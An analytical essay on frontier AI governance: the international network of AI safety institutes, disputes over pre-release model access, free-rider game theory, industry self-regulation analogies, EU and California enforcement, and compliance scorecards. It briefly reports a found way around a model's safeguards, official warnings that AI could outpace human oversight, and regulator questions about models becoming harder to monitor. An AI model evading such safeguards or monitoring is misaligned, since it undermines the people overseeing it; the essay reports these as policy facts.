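In November 2024, Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the UK and the United States founded the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. China, home of the strongest open models, is not a member.

The network's joint exercises addressed the problem that the two sets of hacking results had exposed. In the first exercise, American, British and Singaporean testers examined Meta's open model Llama 3.1 405B on its academic knowledge, its ability in several languages, and whether it stuck to the facts in a document. They found that small differences in how each team set up a test could change the score. For instance, one team might word a prompt differently or let the model write a longer answer.

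Singapore and Japan led the second exercise, which covered ten languages. Safeguards tended to be slightly weaker in languages other than English. Teams also used AI models to grade some of the answers and found that people still had to check the grading. A third exercise in 2025 covered AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps. A tester who looks only at an agent's final result might record good behaviour when the agent failed to leak a customer's data only because it got stuck on an earlier step.

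Ministers at Seoul planned to set thresholds above which a model would be considered too dangerous. Countries cannot agree on a threshold score if a model's score depends on which country runs the test.

The AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* lists eight points that members have since agreed on, most of them standard scientific practice. Evaluators should state what they are testing for before they start, report their methods so that others can repeat the work, and give the uncertainty in their results. They should also consider different languages and cultures. Members had not settled whether to start from a "risk model", a theory of how the thing they measure could lead to real harm. This question is important because evaluators can infer little about danger from a test score without such a theory.

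Their first joint guidance followed at a meeting in Seoul in 2026. The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes the guidance as advice for third-party evaluators on how to choose benchmarks, match settings and scoring between tests, improve elicitation, and keep logs. Three members also published their own answers to open questions.

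- Singapore's institute wrote about testing whole AI systems instead of bare models. It recommended realistic test environments, and measures of how a system reached a result as well as the result itself.
- Canada's argued for openness about the purpose and method of a test. It would withhold details that could help an attacker, such as data on biological weapons or new jailbreaks.
- France's recommended that evaluators with limited time first establish what decision their work will inform, and which results would change the next step.

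The French advice is sensible but awkward for the network's members. When a company is free to ignore an institute's pre-release test of its model, it isn't clear that any result would change what happens next.

### The network drops "safety"

In December 2025, at a meeting in San Diego, the members renamed their group the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain became its coordinator. The change can be read as governments retreating from the concerns they had voiced at Bletchley, as the headline of MLex's *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without ‘safety’* (2025) suggests. UKTN's *AI Safety Institutes rebrand to focus on scientific measurements* notes that AISI had replaced "Safety" with "Security" in its own name in February 2025. The American centre also dropped "Safety" from its name that year.

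The members gave a different account in the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, describing a renewed focus on the science of measurement so that it could keep pace with the technology. The practical argument for this focus is that an American administration that dislikes talk of AI safety can still send scientists to a meeting about test settings. Without the Americans, the network would lose the country where most leading closed models are built.

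The record of the joint exercises favours the second reading as a description of the work. Members were already studying how to measure models under the old name, and they went on studying it under the new one. But the first reading is right about what governments were prepared to say. The British announcement is about trust, adoption, jobs and growth, with no mention of weapons or loss of control. The new name also makes it easier for members to stop at a well-measured score without saying whether the model is safe. (A year later, the British prime minister was warning in public that AI could escape human control, so the softer language did not last long in London.)

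### When AISI lost access

Google gave AISI Gemini 2.5 Pro only after releasing the model in 2025. AISI faced a more serious obstacle in September 2026.

Early that month, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1, a model for cybersecurity and the life sciences, to a limited set of American organisations without first giving it to AISI to test. According to Kelly (2026), in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, this had never happened with an Anthropic model. AISI did test OpenAI's Astra in the same week. The Cabinet Office's whole response in Jones's *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (2026) is that AISI "continues to collaborate closely with industry partners, including Anthropic". An aviation regulator would probably respond more strongly to an airline that had skipped an inspection, but it can ground the aircraft,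 and AISI has no comparable power.

On 22 September Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies to keep new models from AISI until American agencies had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director (Kelly, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*). Stan quotes a senior official who said the reason was that "they're American companies" and described the practice as standing policy for new frontier models.

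The official said that Washington wanted to secure American systems before partners received the models. That is a reasonable aim for models that can break into well-defended computers, and Britain might well do the same if the developers were British. It justifies giving American testers access first, but it does not explain why companies should sell a model to the public while an ally's testers are still waiting. AISI could presumably have bought ordinary access, but it would have lost early access and any special version with fewer refusals.

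On 12 October, 17 days after the request became public, the Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026) reported that the administration had dropped it. The same day, the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) confirmed that AISI was evaluating the latest generation of models, after work with developers and the US government. If these included the models launched on 22 September, the tests came nearly three weeks too late to inform their release.

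AISI's scientists may be entirely independent in what they conclude, and there is no sign that any company or government altered a finding. But their access to models depends on others, and a foreign government interrupted it with a request that had no legal force in Britain. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) described the fear in the UK after the Mythos decision that Washington alone would end up reviewing frontier AI.

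Of the three bodies, only the EU AI Office could have demanded access in its own right. AISI and CAISSI could not have compelled either company, though CAISSI hardly needs that power while companies know that the US government can block a release, as the Commerce Department did with Anthropic's models in June. The EU AI Office's power would have covered Opus 5.5 and the GPT-6 models if the companies offered them in Europe. It would probably not have covered Mythos 5.1, because the AI Act applies to models that developers put on the EU market and Anthropic had limited this one to American organisations. Even for the other models, the Act allows investigations of risks and compliance but does not require developers to wait for the Office's approval before they launch.

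Developers can also restrict what evaluators tell the public. On 30 November Liam Byrne, a British MP, told the prime minister that Anthropic had recently redacted much of an evaluator's published evidence about how it uses AI to keep AI safe (Byrne, *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*, 2026). The Canadian institute's advice allows some redaction but leaves the choice to the evaluator. If the developer chooses the redactions, readers cannot tell whether it removed details because they were dangerous or because they were embarrassing.

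Burnham came to the committee with a letter in which AISI told him that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them, though it was "highly uncertain" about this. AISI also warned that current safety methods have "significant limitations", according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). Burnham called for independent experts, "potentially embedded within the AI labs", to check how developers manage risks. An embedded tester would see models that a company uses only internally, which neither AISI nor Mythos 5.1's American customers would otherwise know about. Burnham asked companies to cooperate and offered them AISI's help, but he did not announce a power to enter their labs.

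Cavanaugh and Camilleri conclude that AISI should depend less on early access. It could set requirements for private testing firms, support their certification, and research how to verify developers' claims and trace what AI agents do. This would give AISI useful work if access failed again, but the British government would still not learn what an unreleased model can do. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, has said that the government will "legislate wherever necessary", and the obvious law would make testing by AISI a condition of selling a frontier model in Britain. Such a law would have covered Opus 5.5. A developer could still keep its most dangerous model out of the country, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5.1, which would protect Britain from misuse by British customers but not from an attack launched elsewhere.

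## What makes a promise costly to break

Companies keep some voluntary promises even when doing so hurts them, as OpenAI did when it delayed parts of Astra. But this is harder when a rival can take their customers by breaking the same promise.

Economists call this a free-rider problem. Everyone gains if every company takes care, but each company gains most if only the others do. Suppose companies A and B are each about to release a frontier model, and each can test its model fully or skip most of the tests. The table shows their profits in invented units.

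| | B tests fully | B skips |
|---|---|---|
| A tests fully | A earns 10, B earns 10 | A earns 4, B earns 12 |
| A skips | A earns 12, B earns 4 | A earns 6, B earns 6 |

A earns 2 more by skipping whether B tests (12 rather than 10) or skips (6 rather than 4), so A skips. B has the same payoffs and also skips, so each earns 6 when both could have earned 10 by testing. Signing a promise to test doesn't change any of the payoffs in the table.

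If a company that skips testing faces a penalty F with probability p, its expected penalty is p × F, and testing is the better choice when that is more than 2. A penalty of 8 is enough if its probability is above 25%, but a penalty of 1 is never enough, even if it is certain.

The table omits harm to the public. If an untested model helps someone shut down a hospital network, patients bear most of the harm, and none of it appears in A's or B's profits. A penalty just large enough to change the companies' choice may therefore be far smaller than the potential harm.

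### Reputation, staff and the threat of regulation

A company that breaks a promise can lose customers, recruits and political goodwill, but only if outsiders notice. The letter from 60 parliamentarians about Gemini 2.5 Pro came five months after the release, when Google had already gained any benefit from launching early.

Employees usually learn of a breach before outsiders do. In version 3.0 of its safety framework, Anthropic promised to show most of its staff unredacted reports on the risks of its models and to let them report suspected breaches anonymously. It also promised not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop them raising safety concerns in public, so an employee who saw the company hide a bad test result could say so. These measures raise the chance that someone discovers a breach, but they don't add a penalty, and Anthropic can rewrite them.

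Governments can threaten to regulate if an industry does not control itself. In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, the management scholar Andrew King lists this threat, or pressure from campaign groups, among the features of programmes that work. But new rules affect careful and careless companies alike. Suppose regulation arrives only if both A and B skip testing, and costs each of them 3. If B skips, A now earns 3 by skipping too and 4 by testing, so it does better to test. But if B tests, A still earns 12 by skipping, so the threat is enough to make one company test, and each would prefer it to be the other.

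### Chemical companies without an "iron fist"

The American chemical industry has tried promises without penalties on a large scale. In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. By 1990, 14% of the American public had a favourable opinion of the industry, down from 30% ten years earlier. People did not distinguish much between chemical companies, so no company could repair its reputation alone. In 1989 the industry's trade association started Responsible Care, a programme that all its members had to join.

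*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) describes how the chemical industry's Responsible Care program worked. Members adopted six codes with more than 100 management practices. The codes set out what a company should do, but not how much it should achieve. A member had to keep reducing waste, for example, but could arguably comply by using less paper in its offices. Chief executives signed a self-assessment every year, and nobody outside had to check it. The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the codes, but it had never done so. One board member called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The G7 reporting system has much the same design.

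King and Lenox tested whether the programme worked by comparing members with non-members. They used federal records of toxic emissions between 1987 and 1996 from 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 firms. They weighted 246 chemicals by how dangerous they were, so a pound of arsenic counted 5,000 times as much as a pound of isopropyl alcohol. To avoid penalising plants for being large, they estimated what a facility of a given size and type would normally emit in a given year, then scored each facility by how far its emissions were above or below that estimate.

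Firms that polluted more than others in their line of business were more likely to be members of Responsible Care. After 1990, members also improved more slowly than non-members, but this difference was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between firms. They therefore found only weak evidence that Responsible Care made its members worse, and no evidence that it made them better.

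After 1990, non-members cut their emissions faster than before, while members continued at about their old pace. This difference isn't visible in the industry's total. Emissions, weighted by toxicity, fell by nearly half over the period, which the association could have presented as a success. Crediting an AI commitment with every improvement that follows it would be the same mistake.

The study may understate the programme's benefits. Members may have reported their emissions more honestly than other firms, which would make them look dirtier. The study also did not measure accidents or how safely companies handled products after sale, where the programme might have done more good.

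King and Lenox suggest that membership worked as a "smoke screen" that made careful and careless firms look alike. In *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, Lenox (2004) separates free riding from the related problems of adverse selection, in which poor performers join to improve their image, and moral hazard, in which members sign but make little effort because nobody can see what they do. Moral hazard is probably the greater danger with frontier AI, because the promised work mostly happens out of sight. Most of the few leading developers have signed something, so outsiders learn little when one joins.

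Responsible Care made outside audits compulsory from 2005. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* followed 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found no statistically discernible effect on emissions on average. Li, Khanna and Vidovic, in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, studied 1,136 facilities over the same years and found no significant effect on accidents. These results don't prove that audits do nothing, since noisy data can obscure a small effect, but they are a reason for caution about expecting certified AI auditors to solve the problem. Auditors can only report the breaches they find, so someone else has to penalize the company.

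### Why nuclear inspection worked better

Nuclear power is the favourable case. After the accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, American utilities set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which sends teams of inspectors, many of them from other utilities, to every plant. Around 2010, a team spent two weeks at each plant roughly every two years and then graded it from 1 (best) to 5. INPO's president read out every plant's grade at a private meeting of all the utilities' chief executives, and a chief executive whose plant got a 4 had to explain it on the spot. The industry's insurer charged less to plants with good grades.

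The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) is a voluntary body, but every American utility with a nuclear plant belongs to it. *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026) quotes Ho Nieh, who chairs the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), calling INPO's inspections "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does". The commission imposes the penalties. King and Lenox report that INPO had twice revealed its own assessment of a plant to the commission, which in one case ordered a shutdown.

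*A Comparison of Government Regulation of Risk* (Taylor and Wolak, 2012) explains why utilities accepted all this. One bad accident could close every plant in the country, because there are other ways to make electricity. A utility's chief executive told the others at the time that "each licensee is a hostage of every other licensee." Government agencies also regulated what plants could earn, so a utility had little to gain from taking risks. In the table's terms, the 12 for skipping was barely more than the 10 for testing, inspectors were likely to catch anyone who skipped, and the regulator could make the penalty enormous.

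The safety record since then has been good, with no major accident at an American plant. Plants have also run for much more of the time, with output rising from less than half of their maximum in the early 1970s to almost 91% in 2010. It is hard to say how much of this is due to INPO, because every utility joined, leaving no non-members for comparison, and the commission tightened its own rules in the same period.

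Frontier AI has some of these features. One disaster could bring harsh rules for every developer, so each has a reason to care how the others behave. But nobody limits what an AI company can earn from being first. Peer inspectors would also come from direct rivals and see trade secrets, whereas most utilities did not compete much with each other. Taylor and Wolak thought the banks had less reason to police each other than the utilities did, partly because people regard finance as too important to shut down. AI developers will resemble the banks more in this respect as the economy comes to rely on AI.

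Even INPO has trouble getting new companies to join. Camacho reported that, in April 2026, only one of the nine companies in a federal programme for new reactors had joined INPO's scheme for reactor suppliers. Several of the others said they might join, and Aalo Atomics said it was too early to commit fully. A consultant who used to work for the commission thought start-ups would question any cost that did not directly help them make money. Any new company that does not join can still ruin the reputation of the paying members.

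### Promises that depend on what rivals do

Anthropic's safety framework used to contain a promise to stop regardless of what other developers did. The 2024 version kept a "commitment not to train or deploy models unless we have implemented adequate safeguards". In the table's terms, Anthropic had promised to test even if its rival skipped, and so to accept 4 when it could have had 6.

Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, ended that. Anthropic now separates what it plans to do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and writes that it "cannot commit to following" the industry-wide recommendations unilaterally. For AI that could automate the work of top research teams, it recommends that every developer make a strong case that not even users backed by the most powerful states could use the model to cause a catastrophe. Its own plan for such a model is to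 run ambitious security research projects, log and analyse all important development work, test the model's behaviour and publish the results. These steps are useful, but Anthropic could take all of them and still have a model that a foreign intelligence service can steal.

The promise to delay remains in an appendix and covers two situations. In the first, Anthropic has or will soon have a "highly capable" model and has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon. It will then delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. In the second, Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor that has or will soon have such a model has strong safety measures. It will then delay until its own measures are at least as good. If a single competitor has one better safeguard that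 would be cheap to copy, Anthropic promises a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily a delay.

Both promises to delay apply only to highly capable models, currently defined as those that could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. Below that level, Anthropic must still explain publicly why it thinks the benefits of its models justify the risks, but it does not promise to delay. If the explanation relies heavily on the argument that rivals are creating the risk anyway, the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve it.

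Anthropic's reason is the free-rider problem. It argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and careful ones would lose the ability to do safety research. It also wrote that this situation "has not yet arisen". The company told Business Insider that the decision reflected "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation, according to Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*.

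Critics were not persuaded. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reported that many close observers thought Anthropic had broken its commitments, and that some now considered all such promises by AI companies worthless. A commenter on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* recalled that no Anthropic employee they had talked to said the promise depended on other companies making the same one. If that had been the plan, the commenter wrote, the policy could have said so from the start. This is the best point against Anthropic, because competition was foreseeable in 2023 and the company benefited from the stronger promise for more than two years.

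However, a conditional promise can have a stronger effect than an unconditional one. Suppose B knows that A will test if B tests and skip if B skips. B can no longer get 12 by skipping alone, so it must choose between 10 if both test and 6 if both skip, and it tests. If A promised to test unconditionally, B could still skip and get 12. The conditional promise works only if A can see what B is doing and B believes that A will respond. Anthropic concedes that in many cases it won't have enough information to tell whether either situation applies. Since the second situation requires good behaviour by all competitors with comparable models, one careless company is enough to release Anthropic from the promise. Anthropic kept the appendix in version 3.4.

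OpenAI's clause about rivals puts the burden of proof on relaxing its requirements, which stay in force until OpenAI confirms that a rival has released a risky model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI presents the clause as a response to "shifts in the frontier landscape". The reasoning is that refusing to help criminals protects fewer people if they can already get the same help from a rival's model.

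OpenAI's text is stricter than Anthropic's when nobody knows what competitors are doing, because OpenAI must keep its safeguards as they are, while Anthropic has no duty to delay. OpenAI's text also limits how far standards can fall, since OpenAI must stay more protective than its rival. If two companies both adopted this clause, they could not push each other to keep lowering their safeguards, because neither could go below the other. A third company without the clause could still lead both to lower theirs.

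### A voluntary signature with binding duties behind it

GovAI notes that laws in California, New York and the EU build on company frameworks. The EU's version is the most developed.

The AI Act places duties on anyone who offers a general-purpose model in the EU. Developers of the most capable models, which the Act describes as posing "systemic risk", must also evaluate them, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. These duties have applied since August 2025. They are broad, but the code of practice explains in detail how to meet them, including how much evaluation is enough. It has three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. A developer that doesn't sign the code must show in some other way that it meets its duties.

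If a signatory promises under the code to evaluate whether a model could help with biological weapons and then doesn't, breaking the code is not itself an offence. But the Act also requires the evaluation, and the signatory has lost its main evidence of complying. The European Commission can request documents, find that the evaluation is missing and fine the signatory for breaching the Act. The Seoul commitments have no comparable enforcement step.

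Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI are among the signatories, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. Meta refused to sign in July 2025, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, but both remain subject to the Act. Signing has a practical advantage because the Commission must take commitments under the code into account when it sets a fine.

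The Commission could not enforce any of this for the first year. Since August 2026 it has been able to impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). It can also require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

Enforcement of the EU AI Act has started gently. European Commission officials, in *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, call informal "technical compliance dialogues" their first tool of choice and write that in one important way "nothing changes in August". The first formal requests for information went out on 24 August, according to Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents developers, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Developers of models with systemic risk got extra questions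 about their additional duties. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies*, dates the requests to 1 September and reports more than 30 recipients.

In November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details about recent safety incidents. It asked how many there had been, which affected the EU and what the companies had changed as a result. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) describes these questions and an open letter from three organisations, including CeSIA, who want the Commission to move on to evaluations, fines and removal from the market where necessary, which it had evidently not yet done.

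The letter's supporters also object that the most demanding duties rest on what developers declare about themselves, and they want the EU to build the capacity to check. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when the enforcement powers took effect. The AI Office has also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers, which may take fewer resources to detect violations.

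A company could not easily avoid a fine by waiting. Under draft rules from October, the Commission would have five years to impose one, and any of six investigative steps would restart that period, up to a limit of ten years (Rijo, 2026, *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock*).

### California and the company's own words

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers of frontier models to write, publish and follow their own framework for catastrophic risks, rather than setting safety standards for them. It defines large developers as those with annual revenue above $500 million. A developer can change its framework, but if the change is material, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. It also may not make materially false or misleading statements about how it manages catastrophic risk. The state's attorney general can seek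 up to $1 million for each violation.

A company's voluntary commitment can therefore become a legal duty. This allowed a watchdog group to accuse OpenAI of breaking the law over GPT-5.3-Codex. Before 2026, the group could only have complained that OpenAI had ignored its own policy.

A company can, however, reduce its liability by promising less. A promise to "consider appropriate measures" is almost impossible to break. A company can also keep its ambitious promises in one document and its legal ones in another. In version 3.0 of its policy, Anthropic writes that it addresses SB 53 in "separate compliance frameworks". OpenAI similarly explains in its *Frontier Governance Framework* that its older Preparedness Framework may use different definitions of catastrophic risk and covers cases where the company's practices "go beyond current legal requirements".

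A company can have legitimate reasons to keep two documents, since the legal definitions do not always match the risks it worries about. But if OpenAI broke a promise that appears only in the Preparedness Framework, it could argue that this was not the framework the law requires it to follow. The attorney general's best reply would probably be to cite the ban on misleading statements, which is not limited to one document. No court has decided the point, as far as is publicly known.

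### Fines against the cost of delay

Whether a fine deters a company from skipping tests depends on how much the company would save by skipping them. Suppose fully testing a model would delay its release and cost the company $50 million. The fine then takes the place of the penalty in the first table, and it deters the company only if the chance of having to pay it is higher than $50 million divided by the amount of the fine.

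| Law and company | Fine | Chance of paying at which the fine outweighs $50 million |
|---|---|---|
| California, one violation | $1 million | Never |
| EU, turnover of $1 billion | $30 million | Never |
| EU, turnover of $20 billion | $600 million | Above 8.3% |
| EU, turnover of $20 billion, fined a tenth of the maximum | $60 million | Above 83% |

A California fine is too small even if the state catches every violation, because it would take more than 50 violations to reach the cost of one delay. Mills reports that a bill two US senators introduced in September 2026 would allow fines of up to $250,000 per violation per day. At the maximum rate, a single violation would have to last more than 200 days to reach the same cost. Small fines can still matter if a finding of guilt embarrasses the company or helps someone else sue it.

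The EU maximum looks much stronger, but that result depends on the size of the fine and the cost of delay, which are both uncertain. Regulators seldom impose the maximum on a first offender. If the fine were a tenth of the maximum, the Commission would have to catch and fine more than four in five offenders to deter violations. The assumed cost of delay may also be too low. A company with a turnover of $20 billion takes in about $55 million a day. It does not lose all of that when a new model is late, because customers keep paying for the old one, but a month's delay in a close race could easily cost $500 million. Even the maximum fine would then deter only if the chance of paying it were above 83%.

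The EU's power to take a model off the market could change whether a developer finds it worthwhile to break a commitment. A developer that makes $4 billion a year in Europe would lose about $1 billion if it had to withdraw its models for three months, and unlike a fine, the loss would grow as long as the developer refused to cooperate. However, the Commission might not be willing to do this to a product that millions of Europeans use at work.

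### When a government can stop a release

No US federal law requires developers to test frontier models, but in 2026 the government found other ways to influence what they release. In June, President Trump signed an executive order under which a group led by the National Security Agency would design an early-access framework. Developers would let the government examine their models for up to 30 days before release, according to De Mooy's *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (2026). An earlier draft had allowed 90 days, according to the commentary *Trump signs executive order for AI testing*.

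The order describes the framework as voluntary and disclaims any licensing system. The president had little choice, since Just Security notes that the order invokes no statute that would allow compulsory licensing and that any attempt to impose it would fail in court.

On 12 June the Commerce Department showed that it could restrict access to a model without a licensing law. It used export controls to bar foreigners from using Anthropic's new Claude Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5. Anthropic withdrew both models until 1 July, since a company that does not check its users' nationality can hardly obey such a ban in any other way. Later in June OpenAI confirmed that, under pressure from the administration, it would at first release GPT-5.6 only to a limited number of organisations that the government had vetted (Stratfor, *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing*, 2026).

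The legal basis for the order against Anthropic was doubtful. Under American export rules, giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country can count as an export. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog points out that a model's future answers don't exist yet, and that the department had said potential access is not a release. Officials could in principle have put the models on a list of controlled items instead, but the category that would have covered model weights came from a Biden-era rule, which the Trump administration had rescinded in May 2025.

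Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the government's decision arbitrary. Amazon had apparently reported a way around the model's safeguards, and the government acted on that report after customers had started using the model, without a formal testing process or agreed threshold. Because the administration and Anthropic were already on bad terms, outsiders could not tell whether the government was concerned about safety or wanted to hurt the company.

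The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls the framework "voluntary" in name only. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, which Lawfare published in October 2026, also treats it as licensing in practice. This seems right, because a developer that declines to share its next model has good reason to fear that officials will find a legal theory for blocking the model. The developer might well win in court, but it would lose weeks of sales in the meantime and would need the same officials' goodwill for the model after that.

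Blocking a release is a far more powerful penalty than a fine because it is immediate and takes away the income the company hoped to gain by hurrying. But a penalty only encourages testing if companies that test are less likely to suffer it. Suppose a block costs a company 6 and the chance of one is 40%, whether or not the company has tested its model. Each company then expects to lose 2.4 either way. If its rival tests, a company now earns 7.6 by testing and 9.6 by skipping the tests, so skipping still earns it 2 more.

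Companies in the unpublished White House framework presumably know what the government expects of them. Because the details are classified, most of their employees cannot tell whether the companies are complying, and neither can customers or foreign governments. If the government published a threshold and blocked only models that had skipped the required tests, a company that tested would keep its 10 and one that skipped would expect 9.6. Testing would be the better choice, even with the same power and the same 40% chance of a block.

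## Whether the promises are kept and what they change

Several groups have tried to measure how well companies and governments keep their promises about AI. Their results range from 8% to 91%, mainly because they counted different things. None measured whether the promises made anyone safer.

### Scoring the White House promises

Wang and colleagues used their 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company has a programme to detect insider threats, to score all 16 companies that made the White House commitments. A company got a point for each indicator if it had published evidence by the end of 2024 that it met it. Leaks and news reports didn't count, so each score depended on what the company chose to publish.

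The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%, though Apple joined only in July 2024 and had five months to produce evidence, compared with 17 months for the first seven companies. Companies scored worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and eleven companies scored zero.

This 17% doesn't mean that most companies leave their weights unprotected. They promised to publish information under only one of the eight commitments, public reporting, and they have good reason not to reveal their defences to thieves. Some signatories also develop few models or none, so they have little to protect.

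However, secrecy about security explains only a small part of the shortfall. If all 30 indicators count equally, leaving out the three on model weights raises the average from 53% to about 57%. The rest of the gap is in areas such as red-teaming, watermarks and public reports, which companies have less reason to keep secret.

The scores therefore measure disclosure, and compliance only indirectly. A company would lose points if it tested its models thoroughly but published nothing, and would gain them if it published a good account of rushed tests. Yes-or-no indicators also give token and serious efforts the same score.

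### Counting the Seoul frameworks, then reading them

It is easier to check whether the Seoul companies published a safety framework, as they had promised to do by February 2025. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list on its website, included 12 of the 20 signatories in December 2025. Six had published no framework: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. IBM had summarised its existing practices and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices, but METR counted neither. Including them would raise the rate from 60% to 70%.

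The count had probably changed little by the middle of 2026. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which uses evidence up to 3 June, lists Zhipu, now called Z.ai, as having no published framework, and urges Mistral to publish a full one. The institute didn't assess the other four companies, nor IBM or Samsung. If no company has withdrawn its framework, the total was at least 12 and at most 18. (Mistral may have a framework that the public can't see, because it signed the EU code of practice, whose signatories must give one to the AI Office.)

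A published framework can still be weak. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), from the nonprofit SaferAI, scored all 12 frameworks on 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in older industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic's scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere's lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%.

Some of the gaps are in the core promises companies made at Seoul. Every company scored below 25% on stating how much risk it would accept. Thresholds often relied on words like "severe" without measurable criteria. Most companies scored near zero on looking for dangers not yet identified, and seven of the 12 scored zero on internal audit.

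Stelling and colleagues also calculated what a company would score if it copied the best practice among the 12 frameworks on every criterion. It would score 54%, three times the median. The gap is widest in governance (who decides and who checks), where the company would score 75% and the median is 20%.

Each of the stronger promises has already been made by at least one company, which is good evidence against the excuse that they are impossible. It is weaker evidence that a single company could manage to make them all at once, because none has tried.

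The bar is debatable. Aviation and nuclear power had decades to develop their methods, and the researchers accept that low scores may be natural in such a young field. They also scored only whether a commitment appears in the text, not how good it is or whether staff follow it, so a careful company with a short document would score badly. Anthropic's 34% is for a version of its framework that predates the February 2026 rewrite.

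### Grades for nine companies

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, grades what companies do as well as what they write. For the July 2026 edition, its staff collected evidence on 37 indicators in six areas, including risk assessment, current harms and information sharing. Seven outside experts then graded each company in each area they reviewed, and the institute averaged the grades on a scale from 0 for an F to 4.3 for an A+.

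| Company | Made the Seoul commitments | Overall grade | Points | Grade for safety framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | C+ | 2.66 | B- |
| OpenAI | Yes | C | 2.28 | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | Yes, as Google | C | 2.01 | C |
| Meta | Yes | D+ | 1.32 | C- |
| Z.ai | Yes, as Zhipu | D- | 0.88 | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | No | D- | 0.87 | D- |
| xAI | Yes | F | 0.65 | D |
| DeepSeek | No | F | 0.47 | F |
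| Mistral | Yes | F | 0.33 | F |

According to the Future of Life Institute's index, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, which are among the companies with the best grades, have all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause by themselves if a model approached a dangerous level. The Seoul text allows companies to revise their frameworks if they explain why, so a company could gradually drop its pledge to pause while still complying with the Seoul commitments.

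The grades are less precise than they look. OpenAI fell from a C+ in the previous edition to a C, but it missed a C+ by 0.02 points, and the institute had added two indicators between editions, on safety incidents and military use. The experts chose their own weights within each area and had to assume that companies' official reports were true.

One of the experts, Sneha Revanur, runs Encode, the advocacy group that criticised OpenAI in the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex. The institute says it chose experts without conflicts of interest. It keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't tell whether her role at Encode affected the grading.

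Companies can score better on some indicators by cooperating or agreeing with the institute. One is whether a company answered the institute's own survey, and another is whether it endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe. A company could reasonably refuse to endorse that call and still test its models well.

### How governments score on their own promises

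Governments score much higher on compliance. Kirton (2026) reports in *G7 Leaders–CEOs Cooperative AI Governance* that G7 members achieved 74% compliance with their summit commitments on AI and quantum computing, and an average of 91% with the AI, quantum and digital commitments of June 2025. The United States scored 76% and 84% respectively. The figures come from the G7 Research Group at the University of Toronto, which has graded the G7's compliance for decades.

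The group normally gives a member +1 for complying fully with a commitment, 0 for complying partly and −1 for not complying. It then converts the average to a percentage, with −1 as 0% and +1 as 100%. Governments that partly kept every promise but fully kept none would therefore score 50%.

The same percentage can describe quite different records. Members would reach 74% by fully keeping 74% of their commitments and ignoring the rest, or by fully keeping 48% and partly keeping the other 52%. The second record is much weaker if members left the hard part of each partly kept promise undone. Kirton doesn't break the averages down, so readers can't tell which record is closer to the truth.

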